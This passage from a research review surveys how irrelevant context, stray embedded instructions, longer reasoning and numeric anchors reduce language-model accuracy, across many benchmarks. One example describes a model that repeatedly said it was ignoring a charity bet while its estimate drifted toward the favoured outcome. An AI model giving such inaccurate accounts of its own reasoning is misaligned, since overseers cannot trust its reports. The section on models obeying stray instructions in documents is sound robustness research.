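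Another approach is to intervene inside a model that is already trained. Kukreja and colleagues linked the harm from irrelevant text to about ten attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the input to another. Blocking these heads from attending to the text before the question recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks and kept most of the benefit of useful text. The recovery on other tasks is encouraging because they chose the heads using simple factual questions, but the models in their main analysis were small and had no post-training.

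### One model on one benchmark in all three studies

All three studies tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, which makes their disagreements easier to see.

| Study | Added text | Clean | With added text | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 tokens of made-up words | 63.4 | 61.3 | 2.1 |
| Rodionov and colleagues | 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 78.3 | 57.6 | 20.7 |
| Rodionov and colleagues | One unrelated exchange | 78.3 | 72.5 | 5.8 |
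| *Lost in the Noise* | Random documents | 78.2 | 75.3 | 2.9 |
| *Lost in the Noise* | Random chat histories | 78.2 | 65.9 | 12.3 |
| *Lost in the Noise* | Hard negatives | 78.2 | 73.2 | 5.0 |

The drop ranges from 2 to 21 points for the same model on essentially the same questions. Zhang and colleagues used the lowest reasoning effort, which explains their lower clean score and leaves less reasoning for irrelevant text to cut short. The other two studies used high settings. The studies also added different amounts of text, and *Lost in the Noise* counts several attempts at each question. Random chat histories harmed this model more than hard negatives did, so the ranking of distractors by harm is not fixed either.

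The studies also disagree about reasoning length. Reasoning got shorter after passages of Shakespeare but longer with hard negatives that resembled the question. At high effort, the made-up words shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by 20% but barely affected the length of GPT-5.5's. Shakespeare also made Qwen3-32B more confident in unchanged reasoning, while adding more hard negatives made the models in *Lost in the Noise* less certain of what they wrote.

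The findings on difficulty conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Rodionov et al. and Zhang et al. compared questions within a benchmark, using the same kind of irrelevant text, and both found that results changed least on the questions a model reliably solves. *Lost in the Noise* compared benchmarks with different hard negatives, so the type of distractor could outweigh any effect of difficulty.

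None of the three studies directly tested whether a more capable model's extra robustness shrinks as questions get harder. The best evidence, a comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 without reasoning, suggests that it need not. Zhang and colleagues have released their code and data, and 20 clean runs per question would be enough for a better test, using half to sort the questions by difficulty and half to measure the log-odds shift.

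## Comparisons of smaller and larger models

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differ in many ways besides size. Families of open models show the effect of size more clearly, because their developers train similar networks at several sizes. In these families, larger models are usually better at rejecting false statements, but some tests have found them worse at ignoring random words and stray instructions. Very few experiments have also varied how hard the task is.

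### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling occurs when larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners among 99 submissions to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. The organizers gave no first or second prizes, in part because many entries did not show that the failures would matter in practice.

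"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" attributes four of its 11 cases of larger models doing worse to a "distractor task", meaning an easier task that resembles the real one, not irrelevant text in the prompt. In one question, models had to choose what a beagle is not, and the options were "dog" and "pigeon". Small models answered roughly at random. Larger ones linked beagles with dogs but missed the "not", so they chose "dog" and scored below chance.

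Another winner, Repetitive Algebra, is closer to a test of distraction by irrelevant context. The prompt contains nine solved equations with the answer 39, then one with the answer 35, then a new equation whose answer is 39. The earlier answers have no bearing on the new equation, but larger models in several families tended to copy the most recent answer, 35.

Some of these trends later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) ran the tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra. Adding one solved example to the prompt turned the four remaining declines into U-shaped or flat trends.

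The recovery was often partial, and on several tasks the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. By contrast, when McKenzie and colleagues had models copy text with a command hidden in it, performance first improved with model size, then declined as larger models began to follow the command.

Wei and colleagues suggested that small models can do neither the easier task nor the real one, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and the largest can do the real one. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, making the real task harder should move the dip in performance to larger models without removing it, and a large model's recovery on one task would be weak evidence of how it will perform on tasks it has not yet mastered.

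Inverse scaling has also appeared on ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 of 1,485 problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by an average of 28 points. The gap is probably inflated, because the study chose these problems for the smaller models' better scores. The problems also had no added distractors.

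### Flipped labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested how readily models follow examples that contradict what they learned in training. The prompts contained 16 labelled examples of each class. Flipping every label reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat.

Shi, Wei and colleagues set out to explain this result with their theory that larger models pick up more noise. The 2023 paper, however, describes following the flipped labels as an ability. Its results also depended on post-training. With every label flipped, one PaLM model's accuracy fell to 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions stayed at or above chance.

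The Inverse Scaling Prize produced an apparently opposite result. When a prompt redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, larger models were more likely to answer 3. One possible reason is that only a single line redefined π, whereas 32 examples used the flipped labels. Neither experiment added irrelevant context to the prompt.

### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, studied a simpler effect they called contextual entrainment, in which a model becomes more likely to produce a token merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt. For example, putting the word "Asia" before a question about which continent Greece is on made the answer "Asia" more likely. The effect appeared in all five models tested, even with randomly chosen words.

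The measure of entrainment is the change in a token's logit, or raw score:

Δ(token) = logit with the context − logit without it.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how this change varies with model size. They used questions about 47 kinds of fact and four types of context, each containing a distractor word. The table illustrates the four types with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The logit changes are averages over all the questions for the smallest (111 million parameters) and largest (13 billion parameters) Cerebras-GPT models.

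| Type | Context | Distractor word | Change at 111M | Change at 13B | Exponent, Cerebras-GPT | Exponent, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 | −0.258 |
| Related | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 | −0.089 |
| Irrelevant | The water is warm. | warm | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 | +0.078 |
| Random | Calculator. | Calculator | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 | +0.156 |

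The exponents come from fitting the power law E = a × N^b, where E is the logit change and N is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the logit change by 0.47 when b = −0.330 and by 1.65 when b = +0.217. The exponents had the same signs in Pythia, a separate model family tested from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

Kukreja and colleagues explain the split by two tendencies that both grow with model size: copying, which raises the score of any word in the context, and filtering, which suppresses words that conflict with what the model has learned. Filtering reduces the influence of "Munich" in a false statement about Germany, but "calculator" conflicts with nothing the model has learned, so only copying affects it. This explanation is an interpretation of the trends, because the researchers did not look inside the models for two separate mechanisms.

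A power law may also be too simple. In Cerebras-GPT, the change for false statements had fallen to 2.46 at 2.7 billion parameters, and the larger models stayed close to that. The change for irrelevant sentences levelled off at about the same model size. These curves are a poor basis for predictions about much larger models.

### Logit changes and wrong answers

A bigger logit change does not necessarily produce more mistakes. Adding the same amount to every token's logit does not change the probabilities, so mistakes depend on how far the correct answer's logit is above those of other tokens. The next table uses the same Cerebras-GPT data to show how much the context changed the correct answer's lead over the distractor word, and how large that lead was afterwards. A negative lead means that the model gave the distractor word a higher probability than the correct answer.

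| Type | Change in lead, 111M | Change in lead, 13B | Lead with context, 111M | Lead with context, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −6.50 | −1.07 | −5.53 | +1.03 |
| Related | −5.71 | −0.55 | −4.09 | +4.37 |
| Irrelevant | −2.97 | −4.44 | +3.33 | +5.96 |
| Random | −0.73 | −2.18 | +5.54 | +8.24 |

If the correct answer and the distractor word were the only options, the change in lead would be the shift in log-odds. By that measure, random words affect the largest model three times as much as the smallest. The largest model still has the wider lead because it started with a much bigger one, so it is less likely to give the distractor word as its answer. A lead of 8.24 means odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in favor of the correct answer, compared with about 250 to 1 for the smallest model.

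Niu and colleagues found that distractor words typically started with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and that context could multiply this by 10 to 100, so many of these words would remain very unlikely answers. Irrelevant text also slightly lowered the correct answer's logit in most of the models they tested, but not in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

Copying would be more likely to cause errors if the irrelevant text contained a plausible answer, such as a number in a maths problem. The correct answer's lead over other answers is also likely to be smaller on a hard question. *Better and Worse with Scale* covers neither case, since it pairs simple factual questions with words like "Calculator". Its models date from 2023 and had no instruction tuning or training in written reasoning.

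Larger models may resist a false statement like "The capital of Germany is Munich" because they know the capital is Berlin. If so, the theory that models rely more on context when they are uncertain predicts that they would resist false statements much less on subjects they don't know. Splitting the questions by how confidently each model answered them without any context would test this.

### Stray instructions in reference text

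A larger model can also fail by being too helpful. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark that tests whether models can work on a document without obeying instructions that happen to be in it. Each item has one real task, such as translating a text or extracting names and dates. The text contains three stray instructions drawn from a pool of more than 40. They look like leftovers from ordinary work, such as an editor's note asking someone to revise a paragraph, or "Output as JSON" copied from a menu.

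The real task appears in the same message as the text, in a later message, or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. GPT-4o then checks five things: whether the model did the task, ignored each of the three stray instructions, and kept the right format. The model must pass all five checks.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models did worse as they got larger. Without thinking (written reasoning before the answer), the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model. The fall looks steeper because a pass requires meeting all five checks. If the checks were equally hard and independent, a decline from 92% to 82% in the pass rate on each would produce almost the same overall drop.

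Thinking lowered the scores of Qwen3's dense models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. It raised the scores of all three mixture-of-experts models, which have 30, 80 and 235 billion parameters but use only some of them for each token.

Su and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design from that of size. Size alone is an unlikely explanation. Thinking helped the smallest mixture-of-experts model but hurt the largest dense one, even though the mixture-of-experts model has slightly fewer parameters and uses only about 3 billion of them at a time. Differences in training could also be responsible.

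To look for a cause, Su and colleagues compared the dense models' perplexity on good and bad responses. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. The bad responses came from 131 cases in which the 235-billion-parameter model failed badly. For the 0.6-billion model, their perplexity was 2.24 times that of the good responses. The ratio rose to about 2.6 for the 1.7-billion model and then fell to 1.30 for the 32-billion one. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are worse at telling the two kinds of response apart. But the largest Qwen3 model wrote the bad responses, so the larger dense models may simply predict its style better.

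The benchmark also depends on a judgement about what users want. Someone who asks an assistant to polish a draft might be glad if it acted on an editor's note in the draft. Humans checked the scoring rules against each text and corrected about 2% of them, but this doesn't show that every stray instruction was clearly irrelevant. Most distractors in the rebuilt GSM-NoOp test were not clearly irrelevant. No scores were reported without stray instructions, so failures caused by distraction can't be separated from other failures.

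Even if greater size causes the problem, training may reduce it. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 similar examples. Its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and text were in one message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt. Its scores on two general tests of instruction following did not fall. The training examples came from the same generator as the test, so the gain may be smaller on real documents.

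### Other distractors in the same model family

*Lost in the Noise* also tested Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found the opposite trend. Larger models generally lost less performance to random documents, old chats and hard negatives. Most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14-billion and 32-billion models performed almost identically.

Both studies tested small and large models from one family, so the kind of distractor is a likely reason for the reversal. Random documents and hard negatives require a model to judge relevance, which larger models seem to do better. A model could follow a stray instruction, however, and post-training rewards following instructions. The tasks and scoring also differed between the studies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distractor.

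Larger models also cope better with errors in their own working. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models part of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. A wrong calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15, cut small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, but larger models lost much less. This fits the finding that larger models are better at rejecting false statements.

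Unnecessary remarks lower performance by at most 6%, even in the smallest models. This may understate how distracting such remarks can be, and so how much a larger model could help, because the paper's example gives away the answer. The question asks for Rachel's age, and the added text correctly mentions that she is 19. With only 100 problems of each type, the experiment could also miss small differences between models.

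### Size and difficulty together

None of these comparisons shows whether the benefit of size extends to harder problems. The GSM-DC experiment varied both size and difficulty, but Yang and colleagues gave no figures for the three Llama models it tested.

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report the accuracy of three sizes of Llama 2 on simple and complex maths word problems. They added irrelevant numbers to the worked examples in the prompt, such as the weight of some marbles when the question was how many there were, but kept the examples' reasoning and answers correct. The table compares accuracy with clean examples to accuracy with irrelevant numbers in every example.

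| Model | Simple problems | Log-odds shift | Complex problems | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 79.0% to 69.6% | −0.50 | 50.5% to 28.2% | −0.95 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.4% to 78.9% | +0.09 | 55.9% to 56.1% | +0.01 |
| Llama-2-70B | 73.5% to 67.1% | −0.31 | 53.4% to 55.9% | +0.10 |

Irrelevant context reduced the smallest model's accuracy more on complex problems than on simpler ones, in both percentage points and log-odds. The 13-billion-parameter model had similar accuracy without the irrelevant context, but lost none on either set when it was added. Its advantage in robustness was therefore larger on the complex problems.

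The 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit a simple trend. It lost 6 points on simple problems and none on complex ones. Although it was the largest model, it was not the most capable on this test, since its clean scores were below those of the 13-billion model on both sets. Qiu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, so differences in how the models wrote their answers may have affected the scores.

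This is weak evidence that gains from size extend beyond easy tasks. It comes from one old model family, and the irrelevant numbers were in the examples, not in the questions. The complex problems were only moderately hard, since every model solved about half of them with clean examples. The effect of size on distractibility remains largely unmeasured on problems that a model usually fails.

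## Experiments that vary how long a model reasons

Longer reasoning, like greater size, usually raises a model's accuracy. But Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning often lowered it, even though the extra time should help a model notice distractors such as irrelevant numbers.

### A counting task with the answer 2

In the simplest task, the model reads a description of two things, such as an apple and an orange, and must say how many there are. The answer is always 2. One to five distractors appear between the description and the question. In the maths version, these are statements containing numbers, such as probabilities. In the code version, they are Python snippets that suggest another way of counting. Each version has 2,500 questions.

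One maths prompt mentions a board game and a video game, along with a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability about who gave them as presents. A friend thinks it highly unlikely that there are more than 38 games, and highly likely that the number is divisible by 2. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered 2 several times but kept returning to the percentages. It then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26, an even number below 38.

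The added statements are slightly relevant. Someone who has a board game and a video game may have others, and the remark about 38 games suggests a larger collection. That might excuse some doubt about the answer 2, but nothing in the prompt supports 26.

### Requested length and natural length

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In "controlled overthinking", the prompt gave the model a token budget, a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and an instruction to use every token. For OpenAI's models, the researchers used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. In "natural overthinking", the prompt mentioned no budget. The researchers sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest reasoning to longest, and calculated accuracy at each rank across all questions.

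With maths distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell under both methods, from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, as its reasoning got longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when its responses were ranked by natural reasoning length. The researchers ran a compressed version of R1, which may have lowered its accuracy somewhat. OpenAI's o3 stayed above 92%, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

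With code distractors, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% at the larger reasoning budgets, while o3's improved as it reasoned for longer. Even after this decline, Opus 4 was more accurate than o3, so a model whose accuracy rises with reasoning length is not necessarily the more robust one.

A few irrelevant sentences can make strong models fail a very easy counting task. This matters because studies that compare easy and hard tasks tend to assume that strong models resist irrelevant context on the easy ones.

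### Paradoxes, grades and logic puzzles

A variant of the counting task uses questions worded like famous puzzles. One question mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. The wording itself distracted models, which often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate when asked to reason for longer. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently by making the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

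In another task, models predict a student's grade, from 0 to 10, from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time correlates most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73. For one student who studied 6.2 hours a day and whose real grade was 7.3, Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In the longer answers, it dwelt on the student's short sleep and nine hours of daily exercise. Across the 500 test students, Opus 4's predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress as the budget grew.

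This is weaker evidence of distraction, because sleep could plausibly affect grades and nothing in the prompt shows that it hardly affects them in this group. Results also varied between models, and Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning. When the prompt included other students' records with their grades, every model predicted grades more accurately, and nearly all stopped getting worse as they reasoned longer.

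The hardest task consists of 200 logic puzzles that require working out from dozens of clues who lives, works or sits where. The grids range from 5×5 to 8×8, and all sizes except the largest include distracting clues, so this task cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of distractors. As reasoning got longer, accuracy fell for all nine models when length varied naturally, but when length was varied through requested budgets, accuracy rose for four of them and showed no clear trend for the rest.

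### Distractors that did no harm

Longer reasoning did not make every distractor more harmful. Gema and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on GSM-IC, using only its most confusing distractors, and accuracy barely changed as the reasoning budget grew. The models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems, fewer than on the counting task, so the test never reached the lengths at which accuracy might have started to fall. The distractors also differ, since those in GSM-IC are simple facts, while the counting task surrounds a trivial question with material that looks harder than the question.

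The subject of the distracting text also mattered. Replacing the maths with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points, even though one remark claimed that 90% of models agreed with a total of 4. The models seem to have had little trouble ignoring text from a different field, whereas percentages look relevant in a question that begins with "calculate".

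On tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, accuracy mostly stayed level or rose as the reasoning budget increased, so longer reasoning did not bring back the earlier failures.

### Is a long trace a cause or a symptom?

A long reasoning trace may be a result of distraction rather than its cause. Ranking answers to the same question by length controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but not for differences between attempts. Suppose a model takes up a distractor in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts always run long and end in a wrong answer. The other attempts are all correct, so overall accuracy is 90%. Among five attempts, the shortest is almost always right, but the longest is right only if all five ignored the distractor, which happens 59% of the time (0.9^5). A chart of accuracy by length rank would show a fall from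 nearly 100% to 59%, even though stopping the model earlier might not have corrected any of the wrong answers.

Requested budgets avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the budget before the model starts. The next table shows how much the results depend on the method. "Falls" and "rises" mean a clear change of more than 2 points as reasoning gets longer.

| Model | Counting with maths distractors, requested | Counting, natural | Logic puzzles, requested | Logic puzzles, natural |
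|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Falls | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| o3-mini | Flat | Flat | Rises | Falls |
| o4-mini | Rises | Falls | No clear trend | Falls |
| o3 | Flat | Flat | No clear trend | Falls |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rises | Falls | No clear trend | Falls |
| DeepSeek R1 | Flat | Falls | No clear trend | Falls |

On the counting task, only the Claude models got worse with longer reasoning under both methods. For o4-mini and the two Qwen models, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy under one method and higher accuracy under the other, which suggests that their long natural traces were mainly a symptom of difficulty rather than a cause of errors. The Qwen models' improvement came mostly from reasoning briefly instead of not at all. R1's fall from 70% to 30%, though the most striking figure in the study, is one of the least informative about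 the effect of longer reasoning.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), which added no distractors, supports the same caution about R1. On MATH-500, R1 was 93.3% accurate at its best answer length but only 44.4% accurate in the longest tenth of its answers. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy in its longest tenth was only a few points below its peak. These length groups mix easy and hard problems, but the results suggest that R1 tends to write longer answers when it has trouble solving a problem.

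Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, went further and compared solutions that followed the same plan. They sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired each shorter solution with one at least 1.5 times as long. Before this matching, longer answers from Qwen3-4B tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25. After it, the longer solutions from independently trained reasoning models were only half a point less accurate on MATH-500. Using more words to carry out the same plan evidently does little harm. But the matching excludes cases in which longer reasoning leads a model to change its plan, as when Opus 4 went from counting two games to multiplying 13 by 2.

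Long reasoning can also begin as a sign that a model is struggling and then contribute to its errors. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 solutions per question from ten reasoning models. Longer solutions to the same question tended to be less accurate, but the share of steps spent on abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors more consistently. When the researchers deleted the abandoned lines from incorrect traces, accuracy rose substantially. This suggests that exploring a distractor may still influence a model after it rejects the distractor, because the text remains in its context.

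Requested budgets have their own weakness, because they change the instructions as well as the length of the reasoning. A model that must spend 16,384 tokens counting an apple and an orange has little to reason about except the distractors. Gema and colleagues therefore tested a prompt that let models leave some of the budget unused. The Claude models still got worse on the counting task, so the instruction to use every token was not the whole cause. The safest reading is that asking these Claude models to reason for longer made them less accurate on a trivial question with distracting numbers. The evidence that longer reasoning increases distraction is much weaker for the other models.

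### Repeats on newer models

All nine models date from the first half of 2025 and are several generations old. *Lost in the Noise* found a similar decline in accuracy with longer reasoning when the prompt contained distractors, but it didn't control how long the models reasoned, so it has the same confound. Results look better when experimenters set the level of effort. When Zhang and colleagues added made-up words to questions, GPT-5.4's answers were more stable with low reasoning effort than with none, though made-up words give a model nothing to use in a calculation.

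Newer models can still return repeatedly to irrelevant material. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user had a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was 40 million or less, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its estimate in stages to 36 million, while repeatedly saying that it was ignoring the bet. A model's claim to be ignoring something is therefore poor evidence that it is doing so. Betley and colleagues attribute the shift to the model's moral preferences, not to confusion, and a single trace cannot show that a shorter one would have been less biased.

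### Irrelevant details in images

Another way to study reasoning is to compare models trained to reason with similar models that were not. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that take both images and text. Its benchmark, Distract-Bench, has 506 questions about charts, diagrams, photographs and other images. An image generator added a true but irrelevant detail to each picture, and human experts checked that the correct answer stayed the same.

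The table gives the models' accuracy and how often they mentioned the added detail. The five models listed after Qwen2.5-VL-7B are versions of it with reasoning training.

| Model | Clean, to distracted | Log-odds shift | Mentions in correct answers | Mentions in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0% to 73.7% | −0.36 | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9% to 61.3% | −0.48 | 16.1% | 39.3% |
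| MM-Eureka | 81.6% to 71.9% | −0.55 | 16.8% | 35.2% |
| MMR1 | 83.4% to 75.3% | −0.50 | 27.3% | 44.0% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% to 66.0% | −0.55 | 12.0% | 32.6% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% to 69.4% | −0.71 | 21.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (no reasoning) | 84.8% to 83.6% | −0.09 | 35.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% to 81.0% | −0.28 | 32.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% to 69.2% | −0.38 | 13.5% | 43.8% |
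| GPT-5 | 81.6% to 78.1% | −0.22 | 9.1% | 53.4% |

All six reasoning versions of the Qwen models lost more accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts, in both percentage points and log-odds. This is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because five of the comparisons share one base model and the gap between the two Qwen3 models is about 14 questions. The weakness seems specific to distraction. When Sun and colleagues applied ordinary image damage, such as noise and blur, to the same 506 questions, the reasoning models kept about as much of their accuracy as the base models did.

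Most reasoning models also mentioned the irrelevant detail more often than their base models, especially in wrong answers. The exception, Vision-R1, mentioned it exactly as often as its base model overall but still lost more accuracy. The more frequent mentions may partly reflect longer answers, which have room to describe more of the picture. GPT-5 lost less accuracy than the older GPT-4o, so a newer model with reasoning training is not always more distractible than an older one.

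Another study suggests that mentioning a distractor contributes to errors, rather than just being a symptom of confusion. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, classified pictures with more than 97% accuracy when under a fifth of the features in its reasoning belonged to distractors, but its accuracy was close to zero when more than half did. Accuracy improved when the researchers prevented the final answer from attending to the distractors' features in the reasoning trace, and fell when they blocked attention to the real object's features.

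Bae and colleagues also found that adding irrelevant objects to a picture lowered accuracy but barely changed the length of the reasoning. Irrelevant sentences in a maths question lowered accuracy too, but they also lengthened the reasoning, much as in the counting task. The study could compare only the lengths the models produced on their own, because prompting them to reason for more or less time did not work. Even so, the picture results show that a model can be distracted without reasoning for longer than normal.

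### Reasoning that shrinks and reasoning that grows

Long passages of Shakespeare made models reason less and lowered their accuracy mainly on medium and hard problems. Adding numbers to the trivial counting task made models reason more and also lowered their accuracy. These findings would be consistent if extra reasoning after a first answer can either correct a mistake or lead the model to abandon a right answer.

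Suppose a model's first answer is right 99% of the time on an easy question and 50% of the time on a hard one. Further reasoning corrects 20% of wrong answers. It also makes 10% of right answers wrong, but only when there is a tempting distractor.

| Condition | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Further reasoning, no distractor | 99.2% | 60% |
| Filler stops the model after its first answer | 99% | 50% |
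| Further reasoning with a tempting distractor | 89.3% | 55% |

Filler that cuts off further reasoning lowers accuracy by 10 points on the hard question and by almost nothing on the easy one, where further reasoning had few errors to correct. The tempting distractor lowers accuracy by about 10 points on the easy question and 5 on the hard one, because the easy question has more correct answers to turn wrong. With this distractor present, reasoning for longer lowers accuracy from 99% to 89.3% on the easy question but still raises it from 50% to 55% on the hard one.

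Several results fit this account. Rodionov and colleagues found that with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, Qwen3-32B stopped immediately after stating a final answer in 68% of cases, compared with 57% without them. Forcing a further check recovered some of the lost accuracy. Wang and Reid found that when longer solutions did better, the extra text tended to contain checking rather than elaboration. On the logic puzzles, most of which contain distracting clues, the Claude models became more accurate with larger reasoning budgets, although they became less accurate on the counting task.

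The benefit of longer reasoning should also depend on how often the model is right to begin with. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length mattered mainly on questions the model solved some of the time, and hardly at all on those it solved easily or almost never. Those questions had no added distractors, but adding tempting, irrelevant numbers seems to move even a trivial question into the group the model solves only some of the time, where the outcome depends on how it uses its reasoning time.

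The arithmetic probably understates the harm on hard questions, because it assumes that a distractor turns right answers into wrong ones equally often on easy and hard questions. A model may abandon an answer more easily when it is unsure of it. The question-like distractors in *Lost in the Noise* lengthened reasoning and nearly halved DeepSeek-R1's score on competition maths. Material that looks relevant can therefore do serious harm on hard problems even when the model does not stop early.

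## Irrelevant numbers in estimation questions

The percentages in the counting task misled models partly because they looked like something to calculate with. A number can also change an answer without entering any calculation. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring.

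Language models anchor too. An estimate can move a little or a lot, so anchoring is a good way to test whether irrelevant context affects a model more when it is unsure of its answer.

### Anchoring in people

*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) set out a standard way to measure the effect. One group of people gives estimates without any anchor. A second group gets anchors taken from the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. The anchoring index is the gap between the median estimates after high and low anchors, divided by the gap between the anchors. For the wheel of fortune it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means people ignored the anchors, and 1 means their estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

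Jacowitz and Kahneman also found that anchoring was stronger when people were less confident. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, reviews a later experiment which found that people who knew the subject well were immune. But Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015), in *What have I just done?*, point out that estate agents, judges and doctors all anchor in their own fields, even on clearly irrelevant numbers.

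In the wheel experiment, people are asked to compare the number with the true value, and in ordinary conversation the number in such a question can be a clue. Someone who asks whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles probably has a reason for choosing 2,000. Anchoring also occurs when a number is merely mentioned, and only this kind clearly counts as distraction by irrelevant context, but Lieder notes that the effect is then smaller.

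### A slot machine and Gandhi's age

*Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) tested the weaker kind on six Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It took 50 factual questions, each with a low and a high anchor, from a collection of human anchoring experiments. One question is how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The model receives it alone, after "The slot machine stopped on 64", or after the same sentence with 79 in place of 64.

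The model doesn't write an answer. Owusu and Feldman calculated the probability it gave to each of nine options, which for Gandhi were 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79. They then used two measures:

- Certainty is the highest probability that the model gives to any option when there is no anchor. It is high when baseline uncertainty is low.
- Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the nine probabilities, which equals the share of probability that moves from some options to others.

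Suppose a model's most probable answer is 78, with a probability of 50%, so its certainty is 0.5. After the slot machine stops on 79, the probability of 79 rises by 15 points, that of 78 falls by 10 and that of 77 falls by 5. The changes add up to 30 points, and the total variation distance is half of that, or 0.15.

Across all 600 comparisons, each standard deviation increase in certainty was associated with a total variation distance about 0.04 lower. Accuracy had no separate effect once the analysis included certainty. Owusu and Feldman conclude that a confident model resists anchors equally well whether it is right or wrong. The main results held when they extended the test to 99 questions.

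The finding about certainty is solid for these models, but the one about accuracy rests on a weak measure. Owusu and Feldman defined error as the distance between the true value and the average of the options, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a model had no idea of Gandhi's age and gave all nine options the same probability, its average would be 73, which is 5 years from the true age of 78. A model certain that the answer was 72 would have an error of 6 years and count as less accurate than the one that was guessing. Accuracy may have predicted nothing partly because this measure is a poor indicator of knowledge.

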